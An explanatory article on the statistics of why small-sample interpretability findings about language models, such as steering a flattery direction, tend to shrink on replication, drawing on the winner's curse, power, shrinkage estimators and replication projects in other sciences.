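# Why early small-sample findings about the internals of AI models tend to shrink on replication

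## What a finding about model internals is, and what it means for it to shrink

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. A typical finding links a pattern in the network's internal numbers to a concept or character trait, and includes a measurement of how much the model's behaviour changes when researchers alter that pattern. First reports often rest on only a few prompts, concepts or models. When other researchers repeated the work, some of the reported effects were smaller or did not appear.

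When people hear about a noisy measurement because it came out large, it was probably too large, so it tends to shrink on replication. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and researchers in genomics, neuroscience and epidemiology have described it in their own fields. It is a plausible cause in interpretability too, though other causes can also make findings shrink.

### What researchers find inside a model

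When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. One can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction (or vector) is a line in that space that researchers take to stand for a concept. That concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others.

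Suppose some researchers want a direction for flattery. They instruct a model to flatter the user, then instruct it not to, average the activations over each set of replies, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the flattery direction. Next they steer the model, which means that they add the direction to its activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction scaled to length one, and α is the steering strength. A second model, the judge, reads the replies and marks the flattering ones. Steering raises the share of flattering replies from 20% to 30%.

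The numbers are invented, but the procedure is standard. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits, with 40 prompts to elicit each. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure on 275 characters, such as a jester, an editor and an oracle. For each character, they generated 1,200 replies, used a judge model to remove out-of-character replies, and averaged the activations over the rest. They then subtracted the average across characters from the activations for the model's default assistant persona. When they steered three models away from the assistant end of the resulting direction, the models became more willing to take on other identities.

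A rise from 20% to 30% also needs a control. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, compares each direction with ten random directions at the same strength. If a random direction raised flattery from 20% to 27%, only three points of the rise to 30% would be specific to the flattery direction.

Besides steering, findings may involve probes, sparse autoencoders or circuits. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features, and hope that each one stands for a single recognisable concept. A circuit is a set of model components and the connections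 between them that together produce some behaviour. These findings also have sizes, such as a probe's accuracy or the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers on its own, so they can shrink in the same way.

### How large an effect is, and how sure anyone can be of it

An effect size describes how large a difference or association is, not whether it is statistically significant. In the flattery example, the simplest effect size is the difference in rates, 10 percentage points. Another is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities move together. The correlation between steering (on or off) and flattery (present or absent) is about 0.12 here, if both conditions have the same number of replies. If the judge instead scored each reply from 0 to 100, one could report a standardised difference, which is the gap between the two average scores divided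 by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores spread around their average. A rise from 30 to 36 with a standard deviation of 20 gives 0.3. The psychologist Jacob Cohen called 0.2 small and 0.8 large, but such labels depend on the field. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) tells pharmacologists to ignore them because effects in basic pharmacology are usually much bigger.

One could also say that steering multiplied flattery by 1.5. Ratios like this are fine when the baseline is substantial but misleading when it is tiny. Suppose steering raises the probability that the next word is "brilliant" from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. That is a hundredfold increase, but the model still writes some other word 999 times out of 1,000. If the model always writes its most probable word, its behaviour does not change. Ratios of small counts are also unstable. If 1 reply in 1,000 is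 flattering before steering and 10 are flattering after, the effect is tenfold, but one more flattering reply in the unsteered set would cut it to fivefold.

The problem comes from dividing by a number close to zero, not from measuring word probabilities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using word probabilities where the task allows, because they remove the randomness that comes from sampling a reply. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) uses plain differences in probability and finds that, as α grows, most of the target words become more likely up to a point and then less likely.

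The 20% and the 30% are estimates, because another draw of prompts would have given somewhat different rates. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, Miller gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n). If the researchers used 100 prompts without steering and a separate 100 with it, the standard error is 4.0 points for the unsteered rate and 4.6 points for the steered one. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 6.1 points.

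A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time, provided that nobody selects which intervals to look at. Here the interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the data are compatible with no effect or with an effect twice as large as the one observed. The researchers could have narrowed the interval without a larger sample by running the same prompts with and without steering and analysing the difference for each prompt. Miller shows that this helps whenever the prompts that draw flattery in one condition also tend to draw it in the other.

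Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. To be significant by the usual standard, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 × 6.1, or roughly 12 points. If the true effect is exactly 10 points, a study with 100 prompts per condition has about a 38% chance of exceeding that threshold. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to these rates, gives around 290 prompts per condition for the customary 80% power.

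### Three ways to repeat a study

People use "replication" for several different activities, and the related terms vary by field. According to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), what one field calls "reproducibility" another calls "replicability". The report uses reproducibility for recomputing a result from the same data and code, replicability for getting a consistent result from new data, and generalisability for finding the result again in other contexts. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar scheme and adds "robust" for results that survive a different analysis of the same data. When a repeat gives a smaller number, the meaning of the shrinkage depends on what was new in the repeat.

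**Rerunning the authors' code.** The same analysis of the same data should return the same number. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to published claims. If the new number is smaller, the likely explanations are a mistake or an undocumented step.

When a language model's replies are generated at random, rerunning the same code produces new replies, so some of the noise changes between runs. Miller splits the noise into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from the randomness of the replies. In one of the paper's illustrations, the replies account for two thirds of the variance. A lucky result can therefore shrink somewhat on a rerun, but rerunning the same prompts doesn't remove any luck in how they were chosen.

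Analysing old data in a new way does little to expose that luck either, because an overestimate that is already in the data usually remains however often they are rechecked. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) reports that the median effect in its reanalyses was 99% of the published size.

In a **direct replication**, researchers keep the model and the method and collect new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) points out that no replication is exact. Interpretability researchers can get closer to an exact one than researchers in most fields, because anyone can load an identical copy of an openly published model, although a company-hosted judge model may have changed since the original study.

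If a direct replication finds a smaller effect, either the original estimate was too high or the new one is too low. Suppose a second team draws 100 new prompts per condition and finds that steering raises flattery by 5 points instead of 10. Each estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 8.5. Chance alone could easily produce a drop of 5 points, even if nothing is wrong with either study. Showing that original estimates tend to be too high takes a much larger replication or a consistent pattern across many findings. A true increase of 5 points would also still be an effect. If a team reports only "not significant", readers can't tell whether the measured effect halved or disappeared.

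In a **generalisation test**, researchers try the claim on a different model, concept or setting. The original result may still be correct even if the new number is smaller. For example, steering could add 10 points of flattery in one model and 3 in another, with both measurements accurate. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model may not transfer to another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing requests that was identified on chat-formatted text but failed to carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

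Results like these are evidence about how far a finding generalizes. They are also evidence about whether the original estimate was too high, but only if the original claim was about language models in general, in which case the first model was a sample of one.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting shrinkage runs as follows.

1. Early estimates are noisy.
2. Researchers report them because they are large.
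3. The reported estimates are therefore too high on average.
4. Replications do not pass through the same filter, so they come back smaller.

Premise 3 depends on both of the premises before it. If every team published whatever it found, noisy estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and replications would find larger effects about as often as smaller ones. *A reckless guide to P-values* explicitly attributes the exaggeration to selective attention to results that pass significance tests, not to sampling or the tests themselves. If samples were so large that estimates hardly varied, there would be little chance error for a filter to select. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) notes that the problem is especially severe when power is low.

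The flattery example has low power because the true effect is 10 points and only differences above roughly 12 count as significant. If teams publish only significant increases, every published estimate is too high, even though each team measured honestly and the effect is real. The size of the overestimate depends on the power.

Premise 4 depends partly on how people behave. It holds when a replicating team will publish its result whatever it turns out to be. It fails if a lab mentions only the repeats that worked or, in the other direction, if only refutations attract readers. The choice of which original findings to repeat also matters. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* repeated only positive results, and expected some decline for that reason alone.

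Researchers who take published effect sizes at face value tend to run follow-up studies that are too small. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) describes how they calculate power from the large effects in the literature and wrongly conclude that their next study is well powered. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives the example of a drug. An early trial suggests that the drug cuts the rate of a bad outcome by 35%, so the investigators decide that 500 patients will be enough to confirm it. The true reduction is 8%, and 500 patients are far too few to detect it. The second trial finds no effect, and people say that the first result failed to replicate, although the drug's true effect hasn't changed.

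Whether the four premises describe interpretability is an open empirical question. There are decent reasons to doubt the first one. Researchers can easily run many prompts, and a study like that of Lu and colleagues, with 1,200 replies per character, should have little noise from the replies. But that study covered three models, a small number for a claim about models in general.

Direct evidence is limited so far, because few cases of shrinkage are known and they aren't a random sample. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites a more rigorous re-evaluation in which a widely used steering method was less effective than earlier reports had claimed. The winner's curse would produce that result, but so would a stricter evaluation without any selection. Lee and colleagues argue that many current interpretability claims lack stable, predictable effects, and that without reproducible methods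 an apparent finding may be noise. That is a good reason to test the premises on real cases, but it doesn't establish what the tests will find.

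## How choosing large results inflates them

Suppose steering truly raises flattery from 20% to 30%, but the researchers in the flattery example had used 40 prompts per condition instead of 100. The standard error of the difference would grow from 6.1 to 9.6 percentage points, almost as large as the 10-point effect, and the threshold for significance would rise from about 12 points to 18.9. Any significant estimate would therefore be far from the true effect.

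If 1,000 teams ran this study independently, about 180 would get a significant result, and their estimates would average about 24 points. The other 820 estimates would average about 7, and all 1,000 together would average 10, which is the true effect. A reader who sees only the 180 significant results will think the direction is more than twice as strong as it is.

### Where the 24 points come from

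Each team's estimate b is the true effect plus some luck:

b = β + s·z

Here β is the true effect (10 points), s is the standard error (9.6 points), and z is the team's luck, measured in standard errors. With enough prompts, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A positive estimate is significant if b exceeds 1.96s, which means that z has to exceed 1.96 − β/s. Since β/s is 1.04, the team needs luck of at least 0.92. About 18% of the bell curve lies above 0.92, so the power is about 18%. The average luck of the teams that pass is

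φ(0.92) / (1 − Φ(0.92)) = 0.261 / 0.179 = 1.46

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. The denominator is the share of teams that pass. The numerator adds up their luck, because the area under z·φ(z) to the right of any point equals φ at that point. On average, then, a team with a significant result overestimates the effect by 1.46 × 9.6 = 14 points, and reports 24.

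This leaves out the one or two teams in 1,000 that get a significantly negative result. Van Zwet and Cator, in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, derive an expression that covers both tails. If θ stands for β/s and c for the threshold, the exaggeration ratio (the average size of the estimates that pass, divided by the true effect) is

1 + (1/θ) × [φ(c − θ) + φ(c + θ) − 2θ(1 − Φ(c + θ))] / [2 − Φ(c − θ) − Φ(c + θ)]

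They prove that this ratio is always above 1, falls as θ rises, and rises with c. For a fixed threshold, power depends only on θ and rises with it, so the ratio falls as power rises. Statisticians already knew this from simulations, but nobody had proved it. The formula gives the following values for the usual threshold of 1.96.

| Power | True effect, in standard errors | Average significant estimate, in standard errors | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
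|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.80 | 3.15 | 1.1 | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 1.96 | 2.76 | 1.4 | 0.01% |
| 17% | 1.00 | 2.49 | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.65 | 2.42 | 3.7 | 4.5% |
| 6% | 0.25 | 2.35 | 9.5 | 24% |

Between the second row and the last, the true effect falls by a factor of eight, but the average significant estimate falls only from 2.76 to 2.35 standard errors. At low power, the size of a significant estimate depends mostly on the significance threshold and the standard error, and very little on the size of the true effect.

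### Errors of magnitude and errors of sign

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls the exaggeration ratio the Type M error, for magnitude. The Type S error, for sign, is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. Gelman and Carlin say that exaggeration becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%, and that wrong signs become a problem below about 10%.

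One of their cases is a survey in which psychologists compared the voting preferences of women at different points in the menstrual cycle, before the 2012 US presidential election. The psychologists reported a difference of 17 percentage points, with p = 0.035, which implies a standard error of 8.1 points. Gelman and Carlin thought that 2 points was at the upper end of what was plausible, partly because support for Barack Obama had varied by only 7 points in the polls over the whole campaign. If the true difference is 2 points, the study's power is 6%, significant estimates are 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them have the wrong sign. (The exact formula gives 9.5. Their figure comes from 10,000 simulated studies, of which fewer than 600 would have been significant.)

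A large sample doesn't rule this out, because the inflation depends on the size of the standard error relative to the effect. In another of their cases, a study of 2,972 respondents, attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child. Known influences on the sex ratio at birth are mostly below 2 points. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant estimate from this sample would be about 25 times too large on average and have the wrong sign about 40% of the time. Interpretability researchers who run thousands of prompts can have the same problem when they look for very small effects.

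Confidence intervals don't fix the exaggeration either. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when power is below 50%, the 95% intervals around significant estimates contain the true value less than 95% of the time. The figure is 85% in the 40-prompt example and 32% in the voting example with a true difference of 2 points.

Some methodologists think researchers shouldn't routinely report these two errors. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against the smallest effect that would matter instead of against zero, which serves much of the purpose of reporting Type S errors. In place of the exaggeration ratio, it recommends reporting a bias-adjusted estimate or the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could have been significant. For the 40-prompt study, the critical effect size is 18.9 points.

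The critical effect size has an advantage over the exaggeration ratio because researchers can calculate it without guessing the true effect. A sceptic who guesses a small enough effect can use the ratio to make any study look bad. The ratio is also an average over many studies, so it can't correct a single one. If one team reports 20 points and another reports 36, dividing both by 2.4 gives 8 and 15, although the true effect is 10 in both cases. But readers can't estimate the likely exaggeration from the critical effect size alone, because they also need to assume how large the true effect is.

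### Inflation without a significance test

Many interpretability papers report no significance tests at all, but it is enough that someone compares several noisy estimates and reports the highest.

Suppose a team tries the flattery direction at ten layers and three strengths, which makes 30 settings. Every setting has the same true effect of 10 points, and the team measures each one with fresh prompts, 40 per condition. The measured effects differ only by luck, and the team reports the largest. The expected value of the largest of 30 independent draws from the standard normal distribution is 2.04. With a standard error of 9.6 points, the best setting will show an effect of about 10 + 2.04 × 9.6, or 30 points, on average.

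The inflation grows with the number of settings, but each extra setting adds less than the one before. It is 0.56 standard errors for the best of two, 0.85 for the best of three, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of a hundred.

If the direction had no effect and the true rate of flattery was 20% at every setting, the standard error of each measured change would be 8.9 points. The best of the 30 settings would show a rise of about 18 points on average, slightly more than the 17.5 points needed for significance in a single comparison.

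These figures assume independent errors, but in practice the errors are often correlated. If the team compares all 30 settings with the same set of unsteered replies, chance variation in that set shifts every comparison equally and doesn't affect which setting looks best. Only the noise in the steered replies, 7.2 points, contributes to the inflation, so the best setting shows about 25 points instead of 30. In general, if the errors of every pair of settings have the same correlation ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

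Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect in business and policy decisions. A decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every individual estimate is unbiased. After finding a mistake in their simulations, they published a correction (2007) confirming that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If two settings are equally good, the higher of their two estimates is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. If one setting is truly better by two standard errors, this falls to 0.21, because the better setting usually wins even without a lucky error. So searching over layers inflates the result most when the layers are about equally good, and only a little when one is far better than the rest.

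Researchers who make many comparisons usually demand stronger evidence from each. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 30 tests, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.14 standard errors, or from 18.9 to 30.2 points in the flattery example. A stricter threshold reduces false discoveries, so it helps in deciding which effects exist, but it makes the estimates that pass less reliable as measures of size. In the example, power falls from 18% to under 2%, and the average estimate that passes rises from 24 points to 34. Van Zwet and Cator point out that this inflation happens in genomics, where the corrections are especially severe, and that proposals to lower the significance level for all of science could make the winner's curse worse.

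Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, simulated both kinds of selection together. They created a brain slice of 4,713 small volumes, called voxels, for 10,000 artificial people. In one version, the activity of about 72% of the voxels correlated weakly with a personality trait, at between 0.05 and 0.14. They then drew small samples of people and kept the voxels that were significant at p < 0.01. With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, more than three times the largest true correlation in the slice.

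Two other results of that simulation seem relevant to searches through thousands of features or directions. Average power per voxel was below 9% even with 150 people, yet the chance of finding at least one true effect was 100% at every sample size. Small samples also made a weak pattern spread over most of the slice look like a few strong spots. When Cremers and colleagues built a second slice that had a few strong spots, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.8, small samples gave a fairly accurate picture of it.

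### The fallacy of the impressive small study

Many people mistakenly find a significant result from a small study especially convincing. They reason that small studies rarely detect anything, so an effect that showed up with only 40 prompts must be strong. The statisticians Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman called this the fallacy that "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger", and Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2020) discuss it in *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis*.

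Passing a significance test doesn't show that an effect is strong, because a weak effect can pass when chance inflates its estimate, and chance moves estimates more in small samples. Altoè and colleagues give the example of a true standardised difference of 0.2 and 33 people per group. The power is 13%, and only estimates beyond 0.49 in either direction are significant, so any significant estimate is more than twice the size of the true difference. On average, significant estimates are 3.11 times its size, a figure called the exaggeration ratio.

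Calculating a study's power afterwards can make the mistake harder to see. If a team observes a rise of 24 points with 40 prompts per condition and assumes that 24 points is the true effect, it calculates a power of about 66%, and the study seems reasonably well designed, even though its actual power was 18%. Gelman and Carlin call this a vicious circle and recommend taking the assumed effect from outside the study, such as from a literature review. Since published estimates also tend to be too high, they suggest trying a range of values.

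Small studies can still be useful. Lengersdorff and Lamm argue, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths*, that low power alone is a poor reason to dismiss a significant result. A study's power depends on the effect size, and critics often don't say which size they are assuming. The 40-prompt study has 18% power if steering raises flattery from 20% to 30%, but 84% if steering raises it to 50%. In the second case, significant estimates would average about 33 points, only slightly above the true 30. Some steering effects are that large, and for those a few dozen prompts are enough to avoid serious exaggeration from a single significance test.

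Lengersdorff and Lamm also point out that a significant result from a low-powered test can still be worthwhile evidence that an effect exists. In the 40-prompt study, a significant result is 3.6 times as likely if the true effect is 10 points as if it is zero (18% against 5%). At 80% power, it would be 16 times as likely. So the small study provides some evidence that the direction has an effect, though less than a large study would, and very poor evidence about how large the effect is. They assume that the researchers didn't run many analyses and report only the one that worked. If a team tried 30 settings and reported only the best, a significant result would be likely even for a direction with no effect.

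### Shrinking the estimate

If selected estimates are too high, one remedy is to pull them towards zero. The question is how far. Van Zwet and Cator analyse the simplest case, in which the true effects in some field follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ. This distribution is the prior, which describes what one would expect of an effect before seeing the data. The best estimate after seeing the data is then

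shrunken estimate = b × τ² / (τ² + s²)

The multiplier is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the sampling variance. If τ is 10 points, about two thirds of the directions that researchers try change flattery by less than 10 points either way. A team that observes 24 points with 40 prompts per condition should then multiply by 100/(100 + 92.5), or 0.52, which gives 12.5 points. With 400 prompts per condition, the multiplier would be 0.92 and the correction would be small.

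The formula uses no information about how results were selected. If the prior is right, the shrunken estimate is right on average among all cases with the same observed value, whether a journal or the team picked the case for being large. Van Zwet and Cator show that as the threshold rises, the bias in the size of the ordinary estimate gets worse, while the bias in the size of the shrunken estimate disappears.

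Shrinkage understates effects that really are large for their field. It also understates the average size of effects when nobody selects results, though by less than the ordinary estimate overstates it. A team that publishes every result, whatever its size, has less need to shrink its estimates.

The more serious objection is that nobody knows the prior, and the corrected estimate depends heavily on it when the data are noisy. If τ is 5 points instead of 10, the observed 24 points shrink to 5, but if τ is 20, they shrink only to 19. Someone who already believes that steering is powerful can therefore justify leaving the result almost unchanged, while a sceptic can justify removing most of the effect.

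Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, suggest estimating the prior from a large collection of similar studies. The spread of the observed results combines the spread of the true effects with sampling noise. The size of the noise is known, so subtracting it gives the distribution of the true effects. They did this, in units of the standard error, for 86 replication studies in psychology and 178 late-stage drug trials. The psychology prior implies dividing a barely significant estimate by 1.7, and the drug-trial prior implies dividing it by 1.15. The flattery estimate of 24 points is 2.5 standard errors from zero. These priors would reduce it to about 17 points if steering experiments resemble psychology studies and to about 21 if they resemble drug trials. The choice of collection still matters, but much less than the choice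 between 5 and 19.

Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, applied the method to 23,747 medical trials. They estimate that the median trial had 13% power to detect its true effect, and at that power the exaggeration ratio is 2.9. They expect both camps of statisticians to object that a new trial isn't interchangeable with tens of thousands of old trials of different treatments. The same objection would apply to a collection of findings about AI models that mixed refusal directions, personality traits and factual knowledge. Van Zwet and Gelman reply that knowing a study belongs to a broad class already provides a lot of information, and that researchers are wrong to treat their own study as so unusual that nothing is known about it in advance.

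When the prior is measured in standard errors, updating on 100 people and then on 300 more gives a different answer from analysing all 400 at once, as Van Zwet and Gelman acknowledge. They justify the scaling by noting that researchers tend to choose sample sizes that make the expected effect just about detectable, so effects and standard errors tend to be of similar size. I expect this to hold less well where samples are easy to collect and researchers choose the number of prompts by habit.

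The collection must also be free of selection. Van Zwet and Gelman call this the main difficulty of their method, and recommend using replication studies or studies that journals accepted before the results were known. For steering experiments, a team would have to record every direction it tried, including the ones that did nothing. Where no such collection exists, Van Zwet and Gelman offer a default prior that roughly halves estimates within two standard errors of zero and barely changes very precise ones.

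Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, try to learn the prior from 326,060 plainly selected results, taken from the abstracts of medical papers. They use only results at least 2.1 standard errors from zero, and assume that above this point a larger result is no more likely to appear in an abstract than a smaller one. In one of their examples, a trial estimated that a treatment cut the rate of infection with a resistant bacterium by 30%, a result 2.22 standard errors from zero. Their method shrinks this to between 1.39 and 1.49 standard errors, or a cut of about 20%. They estimate a 31% to 33% chance that an exact repeat would be significant in the same direction.

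Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails if researchers compute 20 results and report only the largest, because even among results above the threshold, larger ones are then more likely to appear. This happens when a team tests 30 combinations of layer and steering strength and publishes only the best one. A collection of published steering results would therefore be a poor basis for this correction unless the papers also reported the settings that performed worse.

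## How much effects shrank in other sciences

Researchers in several fields have repeated large sets of published studies. In four of the largest projects, the typical effect was about half its original size or less.

The most recent of the four is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. Teams retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to sociology. They used the original materials where they could, and reviewers checked each plan in advance. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. For 49.3% of the papers, the replications found a significant effect in the original direction. For 40.4% they found no significant effect, and for 9.7% they found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

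The correlation fell by 58%. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so the same drop is an 82% fall in shared variance.

Effects shrank much more when teams collected new data (from 0.28 to 0.11) than when they used existing datasets that the original researchers had not analysed (from 0.13 to 0.10), possibly because studies of existing datasets often have large samples, so selecting for large effects picks up less chance error. Success rates judged by statistical significance were similar, at 48% and 51%.

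Psychologists had run a similar project a decade earlier. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from three leading journals. Teams usually repeated the last experiment in an article, because the first is often preliminary. They consulted the original authors and registered their analysis plans. Of the 97 positive findings, 35 were significant again, compared with about 89 expected if every original effect had been real and accurately measured.

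*Many Labs 2* (2018) covered only 28 psychology findings but tested each one on far more people. It had 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and about half of the samples took part in each replication.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The teams completed only 50, from 23 papers, partly because the original papers left out details of the methods and some authors did not share materials. For 97 positive effects in those 50 experiments, the teams could compare the original and repeated results numerically, and 94 of the 97 were smaller in the repeat.

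| Project | Findings | Original effect | Replication effect | Significant in the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* | 164 papers | 0.25 (median correlation) | 0.10 | 49% |
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 studies | 0.40 (mean correlation) | 0.20 | 36% |
| *Many Labs 2* | 28 findings | 0.60 (median standardised difference) | 0.15 | 54% |
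| Errington and colleagues | 97 effects | 2.96 (median standardised difference) | 0.43 | 43% |

The cancer experiments had the smallest samples and the largest drop. The median sample was 8 in the originals and 12 in the replications. With eight animals or cell cultures split into two groups of four, a difference is significant only if it exceeds about 1.7 standard deviations, which is four times the median effect in the replications.

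### What counts as a successful replication

The 49.3% figure in the *Nature* study depends on using significance as the test. The researchers tried thirteen criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest criterion requires the original estimate to lie inside the replication's confidence interval. A real effect can easily fail this test if the original study overestimated it. The most lenient requires only that the combined effect be significant when the two studies are pooled, so it counts the original evidence again, including any inflation.

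López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies like these and found that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to tell whether a finding replicated. The paper then combined each pair of studies to estimate the size of the effect, using methods that correct for bias in the original. These estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's. Depending on the method, 59% to 81% of the pairs still gave significant evidence of an effect. The share of effects that exist is therefore probably higher than the 49.3% figure, but most effects are much smaller than the original papers reported.

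### Whether the original findings were false

Wilson and Wixted (2023) argue in *On the Importance of Modeling the Invisible World of Underlying Effect Sizes* that the 36% success rate in psychology can't show that almost two thirds of the original findings were false without a model of what the replications should have found. Many readers had interpreted the rate that way.

Their model assumes that half of the hypotheses psychologists test are true, that true effects have a standardised difference of 0.50, and that the original experiments have 50% power. Out of 1,000 experiments, 500 would test a true effect, and 250 of those would be significant. The other 500 would test a non-existent effect, and 25 of those would be significant by chance. If journals publish only the 275 significant results, 91% of the published findings are true.

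In Wilson and Wixted's simulations, those significant results have an average effect of 0.79. (Van Zwet and Cator's formula, which assumes large samples, gives about 0.70.) A replication team that assumes the true effect is 0.79 and wants 92% power will choose too small a sample, with only 63% power to detect the true effect of 0.50. Since 9% of the findings are false, 58% of the replications should succeed, and their effects should be about 60% as large as the originals.

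The real replications did worse than this, with a success rate of 36% and effects half the original size. Wilson and Wixted get closer to these results with a second version, which assumes the original experiments also benefited from lucky choices of material, such as a list of words that happened to work well. If a new list loses that benefit and the true effect falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the expected success rate is 45% and the effects halve, even though the share of true findings is still 91%.

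We can test the model on the failed replications. If the original findings were all false, the replication effects should average zero, and half should point in the original direction. The model predicts an average of 0.20, with 85% in the original direction. The actual figures were 0.14 and 73%, about two thirds of the way from what we would expect if all the findings were false to what the model predicts. Many of the replications therefore probably failed because they were too small to detect a real effect, although the model's predictions look somewhat too high.

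The assumptions are guesses. If only one in ten tested hypotheses were true, the same arithmetic would give about 53% true findings and a success rate of roughly 35%, almost exactly the rate the Open Science Collaboration found. But the replication effects would then average only about 0.26, and the observed average was 0.50. The one-in-ten assumption would fit both results only if the true effects were large.

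Individual results are even harder to classify. According to Wilson and Wixted, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* found that in 64% of cases neither the original nor the replication gave compelling evidence for or against an effect. It also treats the correlation of 0.51 between original and replication effect sizes as a sign of some robustness. Effects that were larger in the original studies tended to be larger in the replications too, even though most of them shrank.

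### How much of the drop selection explains

The winner's curse predicts that barely significant findings will be the most exaggerated, and the Open Science Collaboration's results fit that prediction. Of the original findings with a P value below 0.001, 63% were significant again in replication, compared with 26% of those between 0.02 and 0.04 and 18% of those above 0.04. The original team's expertise made little difference. The P-value pattern doesn't separate exaggerated effects from non-existent ones, because barely significant results are also more common among false positives.

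The *Nature* study repeated only positive results, so the researchers expected the effects to shrink somewhat. To see how much this rule mattered, they collected all 3,066 claims in 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% were significant. The rule therefore excluded only about one claim in ten. If stronger selection inflated the published effects, it happened earlier, when researchers decided what to write up and journals decided what to accept.

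Registered reports give some evidence about that earlier filter. A journal reviews the plan for each study and agrees to publish it before anyone knows the results. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* says that more than 90% of studies in ordinary psychology journals have reported positive findings in surveys spanning five decades. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the two kinds of paper and found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of registered reports.

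Psychologists would be unlikely to reach a 96% rate of significant results if they reported every study honestly. Even if they tested only true hypotheses, they would need 96% power. In Wilson and Wixted's model, 27.5% of experiments give a significant result, so almost three quarters of the experiments would be missing from the journals.

The gap between 96% and 44% probably overstates the effect of the filter. Many registered reports are replications, and researchers often choose to repeat findings that they doubt. *Psychology, replication & beyond* describes a special issue of registered replications in which 10 of 13 failed to confirm the original result, but the editors had asked for replications of findings whose truth was uncertain. Still, Scheel and colleagues found that only about half of the registered reports on new questions had positive results. Registered reports also stop researchers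 from changing their analysis after seeing the data, so the comparison measures selection by journals and selection within studies together.

If the true correlation is 0.10, a significance filter alone could explain about half of the gap between it and the published 0.25. The originals in the *Nature* study had a median sample of 206. A study of that size has about 30% power to detect a correlation of 0.10, and its significant estimates are too large by a factor of 1.8 on average, which gives about 0.18. This calculation is crude, because a field contains studies of many sizes and the smaller ones exaggerate effects more. Researchers who try many analyses and report the best one would also add to the gap.

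Some of the remaining drop may have causes other than selection. *Many Labs 2* provides good evidence that differences between the original and new participants, a popular explanation, were not the main cause, at least for the 28 effects it tested. If they had been, the results should also have differed between the new samples, but only one effect varied even moderately from one setting to another.

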